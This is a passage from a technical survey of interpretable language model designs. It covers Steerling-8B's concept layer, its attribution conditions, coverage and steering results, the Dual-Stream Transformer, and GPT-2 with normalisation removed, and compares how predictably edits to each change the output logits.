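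Researchers have met the same difficulty in image classifiers. Some classifiers first recognise labelled concepts, such as whiskers, then base the final decision on both these concepts and unlabelled information from a side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how often a prediction stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the image. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even in a task where the concepts contained all the information needed. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes the risk that correcting the concepts in a model with a side channel may not improve its prediction.

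In ACROS the roles are reversed, since the readable part is the small addition and the opaque part is the whole original model. The known remedies are hard to use here because they retrain the opaque part, which ACROS keeps frozen to preserve the model's quality. Debot and Marra add a training penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is disabled, which made their classifiers respond more to corrected concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) trains the opaque part of a language model to forget the concept that the readable part should control.

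## Concept layers, separate streams and simpler layers

ACROS adds a small correction to an opaque model. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, instead splits the activation into readable and unreadable parts just before the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) describes the model and sets out when this kind of explanation should be trusted. Other researchers have changed earlier layers, either by keeping the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separate or by removing normalisation.

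### How Steerling-8B splits an activation

Let $h$ be the last activation of the Transformer inside Steerling-8B at some position. An ordinary model would turn it straight into logits. Steerling-8B first writes it as

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j .$$

Each $K_i$ is a fixed vector for a named concept, such as academic and commercial publishing. Its activation $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from $h$. The $U_j$ and $u_j$ play the same role for "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ is the part of $h$ that the concepts don't account for. The model has 33,732 named and 101,196 unknown concepts, but in the finished model the sum at each position includes only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unknown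 ones.

The output step is linear. With $W_y$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token $y$, the logit is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y .$$

This resembles the Backpack's formula, with concepts in place of words. A concept can be active regardless of which words the text uses, and the model also has a remainder, which a Backpack does not have.

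Steerling-8B is also a diffusion model. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of generating text strictly from left to right, so its predictions can depend on a few later words in the same block as well as on the prefix. Concept layers don't require diffusion, and Guide Labs also trained small left-to-right models with a concept layer.

The names come from an annotation system called Atlas. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million chunks of text, and Guide Labs clustered the tags into concepts. A trained classifier then labelled the whole training corpus, chunk by chunk. Training on these labels minimises the sum of four losses:

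- The language modelling loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens from $\bar h$.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model computes the probability that the concept occurs somewhere in it, $1-\prod_t (1-k_{i,t})$, where $t$ runs over the chunk's masked tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.84.
- The reconstruction loss is $\lVert \hat u - (h - \hat k^{\text{true}})\rVert^2$, where $\hat k^{\text{true}}$ uses the labels instead of the model's guesses. It trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the labelled ones leave out, which pushes the remainder towards zero.
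- The independence loss penalises correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, so that they don't carry the same information twice.

The language modelling loss can also make a named concept carry information its name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. To limit this, Guide Labs often fed the labelled concepts to the output step during training instead of the predicted ones. In a trial with a smaller model, completely phasing out this substitution during pretraining lowered an alignment score from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. The score is a language model's rating of how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes fit the concept's name.

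### When to trust an attribution

An attribution assigns parts of a prediction to particular inputs or concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* lists five conditions for a good one:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model really uses the quantity to produce the logit |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts an intervention's effect before anyone applies it |
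| Validity | Training included interventions of the same kind |
| Interpretation | The description given to people is accurate |
| Coverage | The described quantities account for a minimum share of the prediction, and the user can see what is left |

Agreement is the most demanding requirement. The predicted change in a logit, $\hat\Delta\ell_y$, may differ from the change in the edited run, $\Delta\ell_y$, by at most a tolerance $\xi$. Setting $\xi = 0$ gives the definition of a computable effect. Validity matters because a model's response to something that did not occur in training may reveal little about how the model normally works.

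An attribution can meet some conditions and fail others. For example, a concept named "sports" might also encode gender. Its name would then be misleading, but agreement would still hold, because one can calculate exactly how removing the concept changes every logit.

Guide Labs only partly meets the validity condition for individual input tokens. Masking a word produces a kind of input that was common in the model's training. But the released method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the word's. The points in between are blends that don't correspond to any token, so the model wasn't trained on them. The scores are also estimates and lack the exact agreement that edits to the concept layer have.

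### Why exactness proves little

Guide Labs stresses that the logit decomposition involves no approximation. This is true, but it would be true of any concepts at all. Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h .$$

With nothing edited, the finished model's output is the same as if the concept layer weren't there. The table splits an invented gap of 4.0 between the logits of "he" and "she", with trained concept vectors and with random ones:

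| Concept vectors | Named | Unknown | Remainder | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | +1.0 | +2.2 | +0.8 | 4.0 |
| Random | −7.0 | +5.5 | +5.5 | 4.0 |

Both rows are exact. One could attach the random version to any Transformer with a linear output step, and it would explain nothing.

The remainder $\varepsilon$ also has to stay fixed during an edit. Suppose a single named concept supplies the whole +1.0 in the first row, and an editor sets its activation to zero. If the model recomputes $\varepsilon$ from its definition, $\varepsilon$ grows from 0.8 to 1.8 and the gap stays at 4.0. If the editor keeps the old value of $\varepsilon$, the gap falls to 3.0.

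With the remainder fixed, switching off concept $i$ changes the logit of $y$ by $-k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)$. Adding a vector $d$ to the concept's stored vector changes it by $k_i\,(d\cdot W_y)$. Both effects are computable, and they never change sign between texts because activations are never negative, as with a Backpack's sense vectors. Setting an activation to a fixed value such as 0.5 also has a computable effect, but its sign can vary because the change raises the activation after some texts and lowers it after others.

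These formulas hold for edits of any size because only a linear step follows the edit. They don't show that the edit removes what its name suggests. In the example, a gap of 3.0 remains in the unknown concepts and the remainder, and part of that gap may well reflect the same stereotype.

### How much passes through named concepts

To measure coverage, Guide Labs adds up the absolute contributions to the predicted token's logit and computes the share that comes from concepts:

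$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|} .$$

This share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a shorter second run (mid-training) and 89.3% after instruction tuning. It combines named and unknown concepts, so it is only an upper limit for the named ones. Their true share could be far lower, because there are three times as many unknown concepts and training pushes them to supply everything the labels miss.

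Absolute values can also make the remainder look less important than it is. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unknown ones −4 and the remainder +1, the logit is 2. The measure is 90%, but removing the remainder would halve the logit.

A trial with a smaller model suggests that the remainder matters. Leaving it out raised the share to 100% by construction, but accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a text. Guessing would give 25%. Gao and colleagues' survey describes this as a general trade-off. A strict concept bottleneck can lose useful information that its concepts don't cover. Adding a side channel restores accuracy but weakens the link between the explanation and the computation.

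The concept names fit reasonably well, with an average alignment score of 3.77 after mid-training. Instruction tuning raised the score slightly, but the independence loss also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86. The named and unknown concepts therefore overlap more in the instruction-tuned model, so switching off a named concept may leave more of its information in the unknown ones.

### Steering happens further back

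An edit inside the concept layer would have a computable effect, but Guide Labs steers the model differently. The method scales a concept's vector to length one and adds it to the activations at every layer from a chosen one onwards:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert} .$$

The change then passes through the remaining attention and feed-forward blocks, so the logit formula can't predict its effect, which can change sign. Guide Labs chooses $\gamma$ by calculating the largest change the vector would make to any logit if added at the very end. This puts concepts on a comparable scale but is little help in predicting what the layers in between will do.

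After the main training run, about a third of the concepts tested never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to a failure of the validity condition, since the model had not been trained with added concept vectors. It therefore included four short steering phases in mid-training. Each phase added a concept's vector at tokens labelled with that concept, then trained the model to activate the concept and favour words typical of it.

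The table gives average ratings from 0 to 2 by another language model, for passages of 128 tokens on 72 randomly chosen concepts:

| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
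| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but text quality was 39% lower than with prompting. It was only 12% lower than with no steering, so much of the difference is because prompting improved the text. Mid-training raised steering's combined score to about the level prompting had reached before it. A fair comparison would also need a score for prompting the mid-trained model.

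The steering phases account for only part of the improvement. In a shorter trial, mid-training without them scored 1.21 for the concept and 0.99 for quality, and adding them raised these scores to 1.24 and 1.14. Ordinary further training therefore seems to have made the concepts respond better to steering, while the steering phases mainly improved the quality of the text.

Suppressing a concept is harder than it looks. Subtracting its vector lowers the logits of words it favours but raises those of words it opposes. When Guide Labs subtracted the publishing concept, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The remedy is to subtract only the positive scores:

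$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{K_c\cdot W_v}{\lVert K_c\rVert}\right).$$

This step alone lowers each affected logit by the same known amount after every text, whether or not the concept is active. But the full method also subtracts the vector in earlier layers, which makes the total effect unpredictable again.

### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute, to test whether the layer hurts performance more at larger scale. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter Transformer but only 4% in Steerling-8B, because the Transformer grows much faster than the list of concept vectors. As compute increased, loss fell slightly faster in the models with the layer. Guide Labs attributes this to the smallest of those models starting at a disadvantage,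 and concludes that the layer hurts performance slightly but no more at larger scale.

Using only the small models, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast was fairly good, but it doesn't measure how much the concept layer raises the loss at 8 billion parameters. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same data without the layer.

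The benchmarks don't show how much the design itself lowers performance either. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven tests. Six older open models of similar size average 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%, but they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on a different set of tests, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B.

Two training choices unrelated to concepts caused some of the shortfall. Guide Labs masked too much of the text late in the main training run and included too little mathematics and code. Mid-training corrected both and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.0% to 44.4%.

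### A stream for attention and a stream for feed-forward blocks

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream in two:

$$t_\ell = t_{\ell-1} + A_\ell, \qquad c_\ell = c_{\ell-1} + F_\ell .$$

The token stream $t$ starts as the word's embedding, and only attention updates it. The context stream $c$ starts at zero, and only feed-forward blocks update it. Feed-forward blocks take the sum $t+c$ as input. Attention computes its weights from the same sum but takes its values, the vectors it carries between positions, from the token stream alone.

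In a variant that freezes the token stream, $t$ stays equal to the original embedding and all updates go into $c$. The value that a head takes from "CEO" at a given layer is then the same vector in every text. Each head sums fixed word vectors with weights that depend on context, much like a Backpack, but in the middle of the network.

This makes some of the routes an edit can take predictable. If someone changes a feed-forward block's output at "CEO" in a standard Transformer, the next attention block could copy that change to other positions. In the frozen variant, the change can reach other positions only by altering attention weights. A head's attention step still produces a weighted average of the same fixed vectors. This limits how far the edit can move the head's output, but not in which direction, since the edit might shift attention from "CEO" to "merger" or to "actress".

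The editor could instead add a vector to the value of "CEO" in one layer. This changes that layer's attention output in a fixed direction, and the attention weights set the size of the change. But later layers use the changed output to compute new weights and feed-forward activations, so the edit can still raise a logit after some text and lower it after other text. A Backpack avoids this because the Transformer that computes its weights never uses the sense vectors. Editing the embedding of "CEO" is even less predictable than editing its value, since it changes the values, the weights and the feed-forward inputs.

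Kerce and Fox also restrict how attention heads exchange information. In what they call Kronecker mixing, one head can add another head's vector to its own only after multiplying that other vector by a single number. With six heads, a 6 × 6 table shows every connection. Independent mixing allows no connections between heads. The model also normalises each head's part of the activation separately, so a change in one part doesn't rescale the others.

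The table shows the effect on loss in models of about 29 million parameters, trained on grade-school teaching materials. The stream comparisons used a larger vocabulary and less training, so their losses can't be compared with the losses for mixing.

| Change | Loss before | Loss after | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the streams | 2.58 | 2.67 | 9% |
| Separate them and freeze the token stream | 2.58 | 2.66 | 8% |
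| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.42 | 2.48 | 6% |
| Independent mixing in attention | 2.42 | 2.50 | 8% |
| Independent mixing everywhere | 2.42 | 2.62 | 22% |

Freezing the token stream doesn't increase the loss further, so at this scale attention works just as well when it carries only fixed word vectors. Kerce and Fox report that their recommended Kronecker design raises the loss by 2.5%, but expressing the change as a percentage of the loss understates the drop in performance. The figure also excludes the increase from separating the streams, because the model they compared it with already had separate streams.

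Kerce and Fox's intervention tests show that the streams do different jobs. Setting the token stream to zero raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89, while setting the context stream to zero raised it only to 3.12. The token stream's larger effect is unsurprising, since it contains the identity of every word. Replacing the token stream with the embeddings of random words raised the loss to 3.65. Kerce and Fox write that this did more harm than zeroing the stream, but the loss was lower than with zeroing. All these figures are averages, and none of the tests checks whether one can predict the effect of a particular edit.

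Another test multiplied all attention scores by up to 16, which makes a head give nearly all its weight to one word. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with standard mixing and 27% with independent mixing in attention. These models can evidently still work when each head attends almost entirely to one word.

Attention this sharp would make an edit's effect through the keys rarer but more abrupt. If two words share a head's attention equally, raising one word's score by 0.1 normally increases its weight from 0.50 to 0.52. With scores multiplied by 16, the same increase raises it to 0.83. If one word already has nearly all the attention, the edit has almost no effect.

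### Models without normalisation

Normalisation is a smaller obstacle, and researchers can remove it from an existing model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in the normalisation formula with a constant, its average over many tokens, which makes the step linear.

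Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replaced one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. They also added a penalty that keeps the standard deviations similar across positions. The table compares the results with models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept normalisation, using loss on held-out web text:

| GPT-2 size | Loss with normalisation | Loss without | Rise in perplexity |
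|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124M) | 3.013 | 3.080 | 6.9% |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.6% |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 1.5% |
| XL (1.5B) | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.6% |

Loss is usually low, but there are rare failures. On a broader collection of texts, the XL model without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.5 for the fine-tuned model that kept it. The median was an ordinary 1.09, so a very small number of texts must have caused almost all of the difference. All the models without normalisation were also overconfident. GPT-2 has a few units that mainly regulate how certain its predictions are, and they work through normalisation. In the medium-sized model without normalisation, these units no longer had any effect.

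We can now compute exactly how a change to the last activation affects the logits, because the divisor no longer depends on the text or the edit. Baroni and colleagues tested this by removing the output of single attention heads from the last activation of GPT-2 Small and comparing the result with a prediction that treats the divisor as fixed. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model, 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero without normalisation. The part of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to the final normalisation can't occur in a model without it.

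This covers only the direct effect of the change, without any response from later blocks. For total effects, Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the difference between two activations by a gradient. On 480 prompts where the model has to choose the right person's name, removing normalisation didn't make the estimates more accurate. The remaining errors presumably come from the attention softmax and the feed-forward units, which remain nonlinear.

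The fine-tuned models also differ somewhat internally from the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the activation at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without normalisation it stays between 300 and 500. A prediction that is exact for the fine-tuned model may therefore be wrong for the original.

### How much computation follows the edit

Much of the difference between these designs comes down to where the edited quantity sits:

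| Design | What the editor changes | What comes after | Predictable effect on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without normalisation | An activation in a middle layer | Attention and feed-forward blocks | Only the direct part |
| Dual-Stream, tokens frozen | A word's value in a middle layer | Attention and feed-forward blocks | Neither size nor sign |
| Steerling-8B, steering | Activations in several layers | Attention and feed-forward blocks | Neither size nor sign |
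| Steerling-8B, concept layer | A concept's vector | A linear output step | Size and sign |
| Backpack | One word's sense vector | A weighted sum and a linear output step | Size and sign |

CoCoMix, which Gao and colleagues include in their survey, is one of the designs that do a lot of computation after the edit. It trains a model to predict concepts and inserts the predicted concept vectors among the hidden activations, where later layers can use them. Someone can edit these concepts but can't calculate the result from the unedited run.

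A late edit also needs to act on the right texts. In a Backpack, an edit applies to a specific word, so an edit to "CEO" misses "chief executive". In a concept layer, an edit applies wherever the concept is active, so if Steerling-8B has a concept for company leadership that is active after both phrases, one edit covers both. But that edit also acts after any other text that activates the concept, and it only helps if the concept's vector contains the gender bias.

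Some edits are useful because a lot of computation follows them. When Shih and colleagues changed a written state inside a model, later layers applied the next move to the new state and produced a new answer. An edit to a concept vector just before the output can only make particular tokens more or less likely, because the model has already computed its answer.
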